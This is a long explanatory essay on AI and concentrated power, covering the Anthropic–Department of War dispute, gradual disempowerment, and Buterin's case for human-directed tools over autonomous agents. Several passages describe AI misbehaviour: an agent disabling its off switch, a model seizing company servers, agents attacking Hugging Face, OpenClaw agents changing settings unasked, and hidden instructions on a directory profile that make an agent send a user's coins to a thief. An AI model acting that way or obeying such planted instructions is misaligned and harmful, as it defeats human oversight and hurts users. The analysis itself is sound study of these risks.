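Forced diffusion works better against corporate power than against state power. A government would have to set the tax and enforce the rules, and no higher authority could tax that government for keeping its own AI systems secret. People can build unauthorised tools without the state's help, but nobody outside an army can build one for the army's systems. Forced diffusion could also spread dangerous abilities, which makes it much harder to apply to frontier AI than to charging ports.

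### Anthropic's refusal

If AI systems replace the officials who might have refused an order, the company that supplies the systems could still refuse. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried to do this in a dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the defence department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either purpose. The company also believed that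 AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing laws.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department's contractors as well as the department, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security, so the two contradicted each other. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

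Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the supply chain label, each based on a separate law. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked hostile intent, but held that the law behind that version did not require it.

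The appeals court's reasons bear on whether AI refusal can survive as a check on power. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Armies generally accept that a soldier may refuse a plainly illegal order, but the court treated the possibility that an AI system might refuse as a security risk, whatever its developer intended. Commanders have legitimate reasons to want equipment that always works, but a would-be dictator would also want an AI system that never refuses orders.

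Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the size of the dispute suggests, because they existed only in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government version had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The department had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that these suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over him. Court documents showed OpenAI and other rivals preparing to take over some of Anthropic's government work, according to the technology site TechSpot. By June, the department said it was about two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

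OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. Barak says it rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data, and prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It also lets OpenAI run its own safeguards and place its engineers with the department. If he is right, the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for keeping, which suggests that the quarrel was partly about who would have final authority. Barak works for OpenAI, but he warns that it is too soon to declare victory, because success will depend on the safeguards OpenAI builds and how well it can monitor its models. He adds that secrecy could make abuse in classified work much harder to detect.

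The government's position in the dispute also has some merit. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. If AI developers could veto how an elected government used their products, a few executives would hold power that nobody had voted to give them. Someone who fears rule by a few has reason to worry about both outcomes.

A law against AI-enabled mass surveillance would be a better safeguard than officials' goodwill or contract terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, draws a similar conclusion in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). It welcomed the August ruling but blamed Congress for leaving people's privacy to "the whims of private companies".

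The dispute continues. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can promise to keep safeguards if the department can declare it a risk over any safeguard the department dislikes. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

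### Does competition keep power spread out?

Training and running frontier AI takes very large computing clusters, and companies now own most of them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that, across 500 clusters, companies' share of the computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. About 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are approximate because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, but they suggest that the US government has legal authority over most of the hardware that frontier AI depends on.

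Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and novelist, agrees that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, but he thinks competition is already working against it. His family's stories of life under a dictatorship in Egypt, where he was born, and his thirteen years at Microsoft partly shaped his views. In an interview he republished in *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), he contrasts language models with operating systems. People find it hard to leave an operating system when their programs and colleagues depend on it, but they can switch language models easily. Naam considers several competing closed laboratories much less risky than one, and he thinks models with open weights further reduce the risk of monopoly.

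The Department of War's experience partly supports him. If a military can replace most of one supplier's AI within months, that supplier has little monopoly power. Competition also makes Forethought's third mechanism less likely, because conspirators gain less from exclusive access when rivals have systems that are nearly as good.

That protection could disappear if AI systems took over AI research and a small lead quickly grew into a large one. Low switching costs make it easy for customers to change between today's products, but they would not stop a laboratory from rapidly improving its next model in private.

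Competition restrains governments much less, and it can even help them. Anthropic's refusal had little effect partly because the department could buy from somebody else. A state that wants to watch its citizens can keep asking developers until one agrees, or use an open model whose developer has no way to refuse. So a competitive market may prevent a company from taking power while making companies less able to stop a state from doing so.

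Naam supports having many competing developers, but he says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

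## Are these two dangers or one?

Naam treats a takeover by AI and rule by a few people as separate questions, but Boaz Barak considers them together. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he worries that power will concentrate "in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself". He objects to both because he thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence.

There is a good case for Barak's view. In both outcomes most people permanently lose the ability to shape their future, because they can no longer vote out, strike against or overthrow whoever is in charge. One could even call an AI takeover the extreme case of concentrated power, in which the ruling group contains no humans.

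But it matters who holds power afterwards. A human dictator needs breathable air and farmland, and probably cares about at least a few other people, so he has reasons to keep humanity alive that a misaligned AI system might lack. Recovery is also somewhat more likely under a human ruler, who can change his mind, quarrel with his allies or die without a capable heir. AI could make recovery by any of these routes less likely, but even a very small chance of it is better than extinction.

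The largest practical difference between the two dangers is how alignment research affects them. It directly addresses the risk of an AI takeover, but it may do nothing to prevent rule by a few people, and may even help them rule.

### Aligned with whom?

Whether an AI system does what its controllers want is a separate question from how many controllers there are. Combining the two questions gives four cases, each with one possible outcome:

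| | One group controls the most capable AI | Many people and organisations control comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI does what its controllers want** | A head of state's AI police and soldiers carry out every order, and nobody can remove him. | Citizens, firms and states use AI to keep one another in check, though any of them could also use it to build a weapon. |
| **The AI pursues something else** | A laboratory's model takes over the company's servers, and the developers lose power along with everyone else. | Thousands of organisations depend on systems that pursue the wrong results, and nobody can switch them all off. |

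Suppose a government runs the only superintelligent system, and its researchers solve alignment completely, so that the system always does what the head of state wants. The danger of an AI takeover is gone. But the head of state had needed human soldiers and officials partly because he could not trust the machines. Staffing an army with systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been a large risk to him. Perfect alignment removes that risk, and with it his last practical reason to keep people who might refuse an order.

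Alignment can also work against a dictator if developers train a system to obey the law, or to refuse to help with a coup, even when its owner objects. So it matters whom a system is aligned with. A system with a secret loyalty would be aligned with the plotter who built it but badly misaligned with the army that bought it.

The table also has no obvious place for an AI system that rules everyone kindly. In an essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak compares this to a parent rewarding and punishing children, and says it looks close to a benevolent dictatorship. People who care mainly about welfare might accept it, but d/acc's supporters would have trouble doing so, since Buterin objects to humans becoming pets even when the owners treat them well.

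### How each danger feeds the other

Fear of being dominated by a rival makes developers less careful. A laboratory six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still finish first. If it is only one month ahead, the same tests leave it two months behind. A company might accept falling behind if it expects to lose only some sales, but a government that expects to lose its independence probably won't, and may convince itself that the tests are unnecessary.

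Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits on its own systems. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization. Both countries would have reason to hurry during the race, and afterwards one would dominate the other. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that a clear lead gives a country time for safety work. In the example above, that is true only if the rival does not respond to the plan by racing harder.

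Fear of misalignment can in turn justify concentrating control. Barak describes a mindset in which the "good guys must win" and therefore must be in charge. He points out that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the United States in Joseph McCarthy's time, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance. Barak thinks that in hindsight neither threat justified the loss of freedom. Buterin worries about the same trade-off in AI policy, where rules that restrict development to fewer people might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent totalitarianism.

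Barak's examples are good evidence that frightened governments overreach. They are less helpful for deciding how much caution AI needs, because Americans survived both threats and could reconsider afterwards, whereas people who underestimated a superintelligent system might not get that chance.

The two fears can also reinforce each other. If one government moves its best AI research into a guarded national project for safety reasons, other governments may see this as an attempt at dominance and start their own. Each project then has less time for safety, which gives everyone more reason to fear misalignment.

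Concentrated power can also cause a loss of control more directly. A ruler who replaces his officials, police and soldiers with AI systems has removed the people who could have stopped those systems if they turned out to be misaligned. Any system that then took control would have a whole state at its disposal. Buterin doubts that a human could stay in command of a superintelligence for long. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects they could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. The comparison applies only if alignment has failed, because an aligned system would not try to get free, but a ruler might be unable to tell whether it had failed.

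### Why does Buterin worry about militaries?

In January 2025, Buterin wrote that if superintelligence causes a disaster, militaries are the organisations most likely to be responsible. He argues that the last half-century of biosecurity shows militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. They are also adopting AI quickly, he writes, citing the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

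A government that passes an AI safety law will probably exempt its own military by default, and Buterin expects it to exempt companies that work closely with the military as well. Such a law could be counterproductive, because slowing down only civilian developers might leave the military as the only organisation with the most dangerous systems. Buterin accepts that legal liability has a similar weakness, because lawsuits do little against organisations that are in effect above the law. His soft pause is attractive partly because it would work through hardware in a way that makes military exemptions difficult.

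Both dangers are unusually severe in an army. Commanders expect obedience and fear that a rival will move first, and secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes. A commander can use perfectly obedient AI systems against his own country, and systems that disobey are dangerous because they already have weapons.

Buterin's point about exemptions is convincing. The US defence department went further than seeking an exemption when it punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on Claude. Buterin's claim that militaries are the most likely culprits is harder to support. The attack on Hugging Face came from a company's tests, and companies own most of the computing power used for AI. Since armies currently buy frontier models instead of training their own, a dangerously misaligned model would probably appear first at a developer. Militaries look more likely to be responsible if the disaster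 comes from how people use a model, or if governments take over frontier AI development.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without a hostile AI system or a dictator. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as governments, businesses and other institutions stop needing people.

People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to serve people reasonably well because they depend on human work and thought. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a state that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

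The clearest example is the economy. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to produce mostly what people want. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, companies would no longer need to pay people for it and would lose that reason to serve them.

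This outcome can happen even if no company wants it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide. A business can copy an AI system in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the machines more necessary. People may get little warning from wages. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

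Governments could change in a similar way. States that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and it could also use AI for the policing and administration that once required people's cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed human followers, so beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove this limit. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out the same personality in models from other companies.

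Using one of these systems to repair another could still leave people with less influence. If AI took most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on their taxes. Companies would also have more money to spend on influencing policy and public opinion.

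Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer secure basic needs. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100, and later direct 180 in an economy of 1,000. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 18 percent. They may notice only that they are richer. If AI-run businesses then outbid them for land and energy, relative disempowerment could become absolute.

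Aligning each AI system with its user would not necessarily stop any of this. One company's purchasing system and the systems at every other company can all do exactly what their companies ask while people as a whole lose influence.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a restriction is, the more a company or country gains by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the problem. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed their paper but knew of no good solution either.

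In late 2026, AI executives were arguing over whether anyone wanted to hand over control to AI deliberately. Amodei rejected the accusation that he did, calling it "a terrible idea" to turn governance over to AI in a reply quoted by Zvi. He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car or design a drug, about which he has mixed feelings. The distinction is sensible, but gradual disempowerment makes it hard to rely on. If companies and agencies automate enough separate tasks, people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it away.

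### Would somebody still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at the two familiar dangers rather than an important third one.

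He argues that if AI systems did all the work without being paid, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems were paid, competition from cheap new copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would also keep their influence over culture, because they would be paying for it.

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how presidents and chief executives would lose power if alignment were solved. They would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal with one another. He guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

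This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it offers little comfort to most people. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of humans would own significant capital. Even the owners would be less secure than they look. A person who lives entirely on investments has no other income if the state stops protecting her property, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

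Owning something in name may not mean controlling it, either. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. But this example also partly supports Davidson, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

"Solved alignment" also leaves open whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the president personally, the result could be a dictatorship. If they served the institution, the president might approve decisions he could neither understand nor safely reject. Davidson would answer that a truthful adviser could explain in time what was happening. That seems likely if officials want to hear the explanation and their rivals will cooperate.

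Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagines about 20 frontier AI companies in several competing blocs, with AI systems that don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. People who hand more decisions to these systems get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They also come to prefer AI that doesn't tell them what humanity is losing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would be working on alignment for years.

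Davidson thinks people could wait and respond to the problem as it appears, since it would develop slowly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related doubt, that the argument counts the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out conflict and resistance. People act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe AI will make them irrelevant may revolt long before it does. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

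Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies would use their wealth to weaken resistance, and that governments with AI police could stop protests before they had any effect. But these obstacles would be greatest late in the process, whereas workers and voters have a lot of influence now. Jedlička is right that they may use it, but they may not use it well. A frightened public could give emergency powers to a leader who promises to protect it from AI.

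### Do d/acc's two reasons cover it?

The two dangers describe the results of a gradual loss of control better than its cause. A small group of owners and officials could keep control while everyone else became irrelevant, which would be concentration of power, or nobody might be able to correct or replace the AI systems running the economy and the state, which would be loss of control. Either could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system trying to take it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents instead of one.

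Buterin's worry that humans would become pets comes closer to the cause, because he also blamed competition. Without this worry, d/acc would have no explanation of how people could lose control when nobody attacks them.

D/acc's usual remedies fit this problem poorly. Vaccines and secure phones protect people from an attacker, but this problem has no attacker. Spreading AI among more companies and countries would make a dictatorship less likely, but it could also increase the competition that pushes people out. Better defences would not make up for that, because people would still need a way to remain useful to institutions that could otherwise do without them.

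## Why does d/acc favour tools that extend people over autonomous agents?

Institutions are more likely to keep needing people if AI makes them more capable instead of replacing them. Buterin therefore favours augmentation tools, which extend what people can do under their continued direction. An autonomous agent takes a goal and works towards it for long periods on its own. The same model can be used either way. A coding assistant that asks before each change is a tool, but it becomes much more like an agent if its user leaves it to work overnight.

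This preference suits someone who is unsure how powerful AI will become. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, describes two camps. One expects AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, without yet replacing everything people do, and wants all of humanity to share in it. The other thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and is appalled that companies are still building it at full speed. Buterin says he has only medium confidence about any of this, so he has reason to look for a kind of AI that would be acceptable whichever camp is right.

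### How do both dangers lead to the same tools?

The shipping company's AI agent could deliver more parcels on time by disabling its off switch. If the same model only suggested routes to a dispatcher, it could not reach the switch without her help. She would have to carry out each step of any harmful plan, so she would have many chances to notice it. A tool can still be misaligned, and a dispatcher who trusts it may follow bad advice out of habit, but it is less able to act on a goal of its own.

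Ownership matters more for the danger of rule by a few. If many people have tools of similar quality, nobody can dominate the rest by being the only one who has them.

The user of an assistant such as ChatGPT directs each exchange, which leaves the model little room to carry out a long plan. But the assistant runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can read what people type, change how the model answers or cut off access for a whole country. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) says he is deeply scared of "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" just as encrypted messaging was becoming normal. A government that controlled the developer would already have much of what it needed for mass surveillance.

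Giving everyone a copy of an autonomous agent would prevent a monopoly, but nobody could switch off all the copies. In February 2026, a developer who goes by Sigil described creating an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and make copies of itself. Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He thinks such agents currently produce junk instead of solving people's problems, and will raise the risk of an irreversible disaster for humans once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

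Users may not control their own agents even when the software is released freely. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spread very quickly in early 2026. Security researchers quoted by Buterin found that its agents could change critical settings without asking a person, and that a malicious web page could take one over. One group found malicious instructions in about 15 percent of the add-on "skills" it examined.

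Buterin wants AI that its user both controls and owns, but this offers only limited protection against concentrated power. Suppose a tax agency gives its 1,000 officials software that makes each of them twenty times as productive. The agency's leaders could then keep only the 50 most loyal officials and still get all the work done. People would still direct every tool, but far fewer of them could refuse an order or warn a journalist. The public would be safer only if people outside the agency had similar tools and could use them to check what it was doing.

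### "Mecha suits for the human mind"

Buterin does not expect simple tools to be enough forever. In 2025 he restated a sequence from his first essay:

- Today, developers build AI as tools instead of highly autonomous agents.
- Next, they make the feedback between people and AI faster, using virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical signals in muscles, and brain-computer interfaces.
- Eventually, superintelligence takes the form of a close combination of people and machines.

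He calls the aim "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots of Japanese science fiction, which a pilot steers from inside. The image fits his worries about both misaligned AI and concentrated human power, because a suit does nothing without its pilot, and an army of suits would need many pilots. He contrasts the suits with "new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life", which he thinks are the most likely to go rogue.

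Buterin overstates the case when he adds that mecha-suit AI would not cause a catastrophe unless its user wanted one. His own list of concerns from April 2026 includes a model that makes a mistake, one that follows a stranger's hidden instructions, and one whose developer trained it to betray its user when a certain trigger appears.

In February 2026 Buterin also objected to the phrase "work on AGI" because he thinks it leaves out the direction of the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Coinspeaker reports that he wants Ethereum's technology to be used to steer AI towards systems that people can verify and that nobody controls centrally. The wording matters because a developer who sets out to build AGI could count a fully autonomous worker as a success, even though Buterin would consider it a step in the wrong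 direction.

He wants to go beyond tools because he thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips. He doubts that any number of people operating tools by hand could compete with a system that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. Brain-computer interfaces could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and might also take less mental effort to use.

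But faster communication solves only part of the problem, because a person also needs time to reach a judgement. If a person takes ten seconds to read a request and click "approve", an AI a thousand times faster can do nearly three hours' worth of human thinking in that time. A better interface that cut the delay to ten milliseconds would reduce this to ten seconds' worth. But if the person also needs a minute to consider the request, the AI has time for almost 17 hours' worth.

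This helps explain why the later stages of Buterin's plan include biological improvements to the brain and perhaps running human minds on computers, which he admits gets weird. He adds that people could protect themselves with backups if they no longer depended on their bodies. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* sorts people into four groups: those who want helpful AI, autonomous AI, "supercharged" human brains, or no transformative AI. Buterin starts with helpful AI and moves towards enhanced brains because he doubts that helpful AI will stay competitive.

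Either kind of coupling could undermine the reasons for wanting it. If most of the thinking happens in the machine, the person may not really be in control. Somebody whose mind ran on a company's servers would also depend on that company far more than any ChatGPT user does. Buterin's first stage relies on tools people already use, but his last is mostly a hope about what people could become without losing control.

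### Running AI at home

Buterin tried to put the first stage into practice in his April 2026 setup, which he presents as a starting point. He runs a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weights model, on a laptop with a high-end graphics chip. It produces 90 tokens a second, above the 50 he considers tolerable. A 122-billion-parameter version would not run on that laptop, and it ran at only 18 to 22 tokens a second on two other machines.

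He does most of this work inside a sandbox, which lets the model see only the files he chooses. A separate program lets the model read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but he has to confirm any message to someone else. He suggests a similar rule for cryptocurrency wallets, perhaps letting a model spend up to $100 a day without confirmation.

The rule for wallets addresses theft through hidden instructions to a user's AI agent. Ethereum has a directory that links readable names to wallet addresses. Asianet Newsable's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready* describes Buterin's example of a directory profile with hidden instructions that make a visitor's agent send all her coins to a thief while she believes it is acting for her.

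Buterin proposes that risky actions need approval from both the human and the model, because he hopes they will make different mistakes. Suppose a person approves 5 percent of harmful requests and a model approves 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.5 percent get past both. But if the same cleverly written messages fool both, the figure could be as high as 5 percent, and the model would add no protection. In Buterin's own test, the model first refused to send a scam email and then warned him to reconsider, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one obvious scam.

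Local models also have limits. Buterin found that Qwen could write a flashcard program or the game Snake at the first attempt, but it failed at difficult cryptographic code, even after he tried to make it fix its mistakes. He eventually gave the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concludes that laptops aren't powerful enough to run an agent that keeps improving a program by itself. People who want the best available help still have to get it from a company.

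### Using a company's model without trusting the company

Buterin wants people to be able to use these remote models while revealing as little as possible. His proposal has several layers:

- A model on the user's own device removes private details from a question before sending it.
- Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, let the user make a request without identifying herself. The company cannot even tell that two requests came from the same person.
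- A mixnet, which passes messages through a series of relays, hides her internet address.
- The company runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to let out nothing except the result.

The user's device then checks a cryptographic signature from the hardware to confirm which program is running. This is client-side verification, which lets people check a claim on their own devices instead of trusting a company. Buterin recommends the same principle for reading the Ethereum blockchain.

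Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, describes a working prototype that protects a conversation all the way from a user's device to a model on trusted hardware in the cloud. The researchers wrote it themselves because they found no existing code for the whole route. Buterin warns that people break trusted hardware "all the time", so he sees it as a way to reduce leaks, not a guarantee. Stronger encryption would let a company run a model on data it could not read, but it is still so slow that anyone who could afford to use it could run the same model at home.

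Privacy also doesn't give users control over a model, since a company that cannot read their questions can still raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Anonymous access can also make abuse harder to catch. Barak hoped that developers could detect mass surveillance because it requires so many requests, but a developer that cannot link requests might not notice. Buterin's design includes a way to penalise abusive requests, though somebody still has to decide which requests are abusive.

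### Can AI help people vote without governing them?

Members of decentralized autonomous organisations can vote on decisions recorded on a blockchain, but many don't, which leaves a few large token holders with most of the influence. In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each member an "AI Steward", a personal AI agent trained on the member's past actions that would vote automatically.

BeTrueCore, which is developing a rival voting system, agrees with Buterin about the problem but rejects his remedy. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* argues that people should cast their own votes and that cryptography should keep those votes secret. The objection is fair by Buterin's standards, because a steward that votes for someone without asking lengthens the feedback distance between them. Still, a member facing hundreds of proposals might otherwise ignore them all, so the steward could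 leave her with more influence than she has now. It would be closer to an augmentation tool if it asked her whenever it could not confidently predict her vote.

"Deep funding", which Buterin described in 2025, gives people a clearer role. It is a method for dividing money among open-source projects, which often depend on one another. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. People handle such comparisons better than broad questions about value. In one study he cites, for example, people would pay about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000.

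Each juror judges only a small random sample of the comparisons. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the rest, and the final result is the weighted combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. Buterin describes the models as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. No single developer's model determines where the money goes, and a model whose estimates keep differing from the jurors' answers should lose influence.

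*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a May 2026 interview (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. Deep funding fits that description better than automatic voting does, though dividing a research budget is much easier than running a country.

### Do attackers get mecha suits too?

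A tool that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a murderer too. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power both to improve it and to damage it. Augmentation could give a would-be attacker skills that he lacks and cannot safely seek from an expert. Shortening the feedback distance would not stop him, because he wants the harmful result.

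Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander, who calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, and logical debate an asymmetric one because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right. Augmenting people in general looks symmetric, so Buterin proposes concentrating on tools that help defenders more than attackers, such as models that detect scams and software mathematically proven to behave as intended.

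This is a good reply for those tools, because a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is of little use to someone looking for one. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, which can help with both attack and defence. If Nielsen's recipes for ruin exist, having more defenders than attackers would offer little protection. Whether widespread augmentation makes the world safer therefore depends on the balance between offence and defence in each field, and there is little evidence for Buterin's optimism about the worst weapons.

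### Who gets the hardware?

Buterin admits that the laptops he recommends are expensive. He suggests that people who cannot afford one buy a shared computer with friends and connect to it remotely. This is practical advice for people with some money and technical skill, but it does not put them on an equal footing with a company that owns a data centre.

Hardware does get cheaper, and Buterin estimates that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. If so, most people will eventually get today's best capabilities, but by then the owners of the largest computers will be five years further ahead. In a period of rapid progress, that lead could let them rule everyone else. Cheaper hardware also means that a dangerous capability will not stay confined to large data centres.

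Implants could make this inequality much worse. Buterin notes that the leading brain-computer interface projects are proprietary, as are those for muscle sensors and eye trackers, which might serve as milder alternatives. If a maker starts to abuse its users, an implant is harder to give up than a phone. If an employer expected staff to have one, those who refused would also lose their jobs. An interface that only the rich could afford would create a different kind of ruling group, whose members really were more capable than everyone else.

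Buterin's main reply is to fund open-source versions through methods such as deep funding. This would address who controls the software, and perhaps the price, but he offers it as a goal, not something that has worked for implants. There is better evidence for equal access to language models, which people can already run at home, than to anything connected to the brain.

### Can people keep up?

The hardest objection for d/acc is that AI systems that wait for people will lose to systems that don't, and that this disadvantage grows as AI improves. Suppose a system needs an hour to finish a project and stops five times for approval, waiting half an hour each time. The project takes three and a half hours, compared with one hour for an agent that never stops. If both systems become ten times faster, the agent needs six minutes, but the supervised system still needs two hours and 36 minutes,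 which is 26 times as long.

AI companies are already giving their systems more responsibility. In September 2026, Anthropic, which publicly worries about losing control of AI, reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work, so this isn't evidence that researchers have become unnecessary, but it is a large change in six months.

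Consumers may face the same temptation. Komaitis and Chowdhury wrote *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (2026) just after Meta launched Muse, an autonomous personal agent. They compare AI agents to brokers and estate agents, who act for clients but may not know everything the clients want. A broker's misunderstanding affects a few people, but millions may rely on the same AI agent, so a similar misunderstanding could matter far more.

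In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI. This generalisation comes from someone whose company made that bet, but it matches the incentives in the example above.

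One reply is that human checks are worth the delay when mistakes can do serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face and the flaws in OpenClaw are good evidence that unsupervised agents can make such mistakes. A bank might reasonably wait half an hour to avoid sending its money to a thief, and making users legally liable for harm would give more of them a reason to wait. This reply is weaker when a rival benefits from moving faster and somebody else suffers the harm.

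Companies might also agree to limits. According to a reply by Amodei that Zvi quotes, Anthropic said in early November that it would probably be unsafe to let Claude develop one frontier model after another unless people supervised and understood the work. Amodei has suggested restricting that process in case AI improves faster than people can control it. These statements are evidence that at least one leading developer sees the danger, but not that it would keep its researchers in charge while a competitor pulled ahead.

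Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Zvi replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. In *AI #197*, Zvi expects very strong forces to push towards handing control to AI once superintelligence exists, and thinks all the known alternatives would then look even worse. He sees this as a reason not to build superintelligence.

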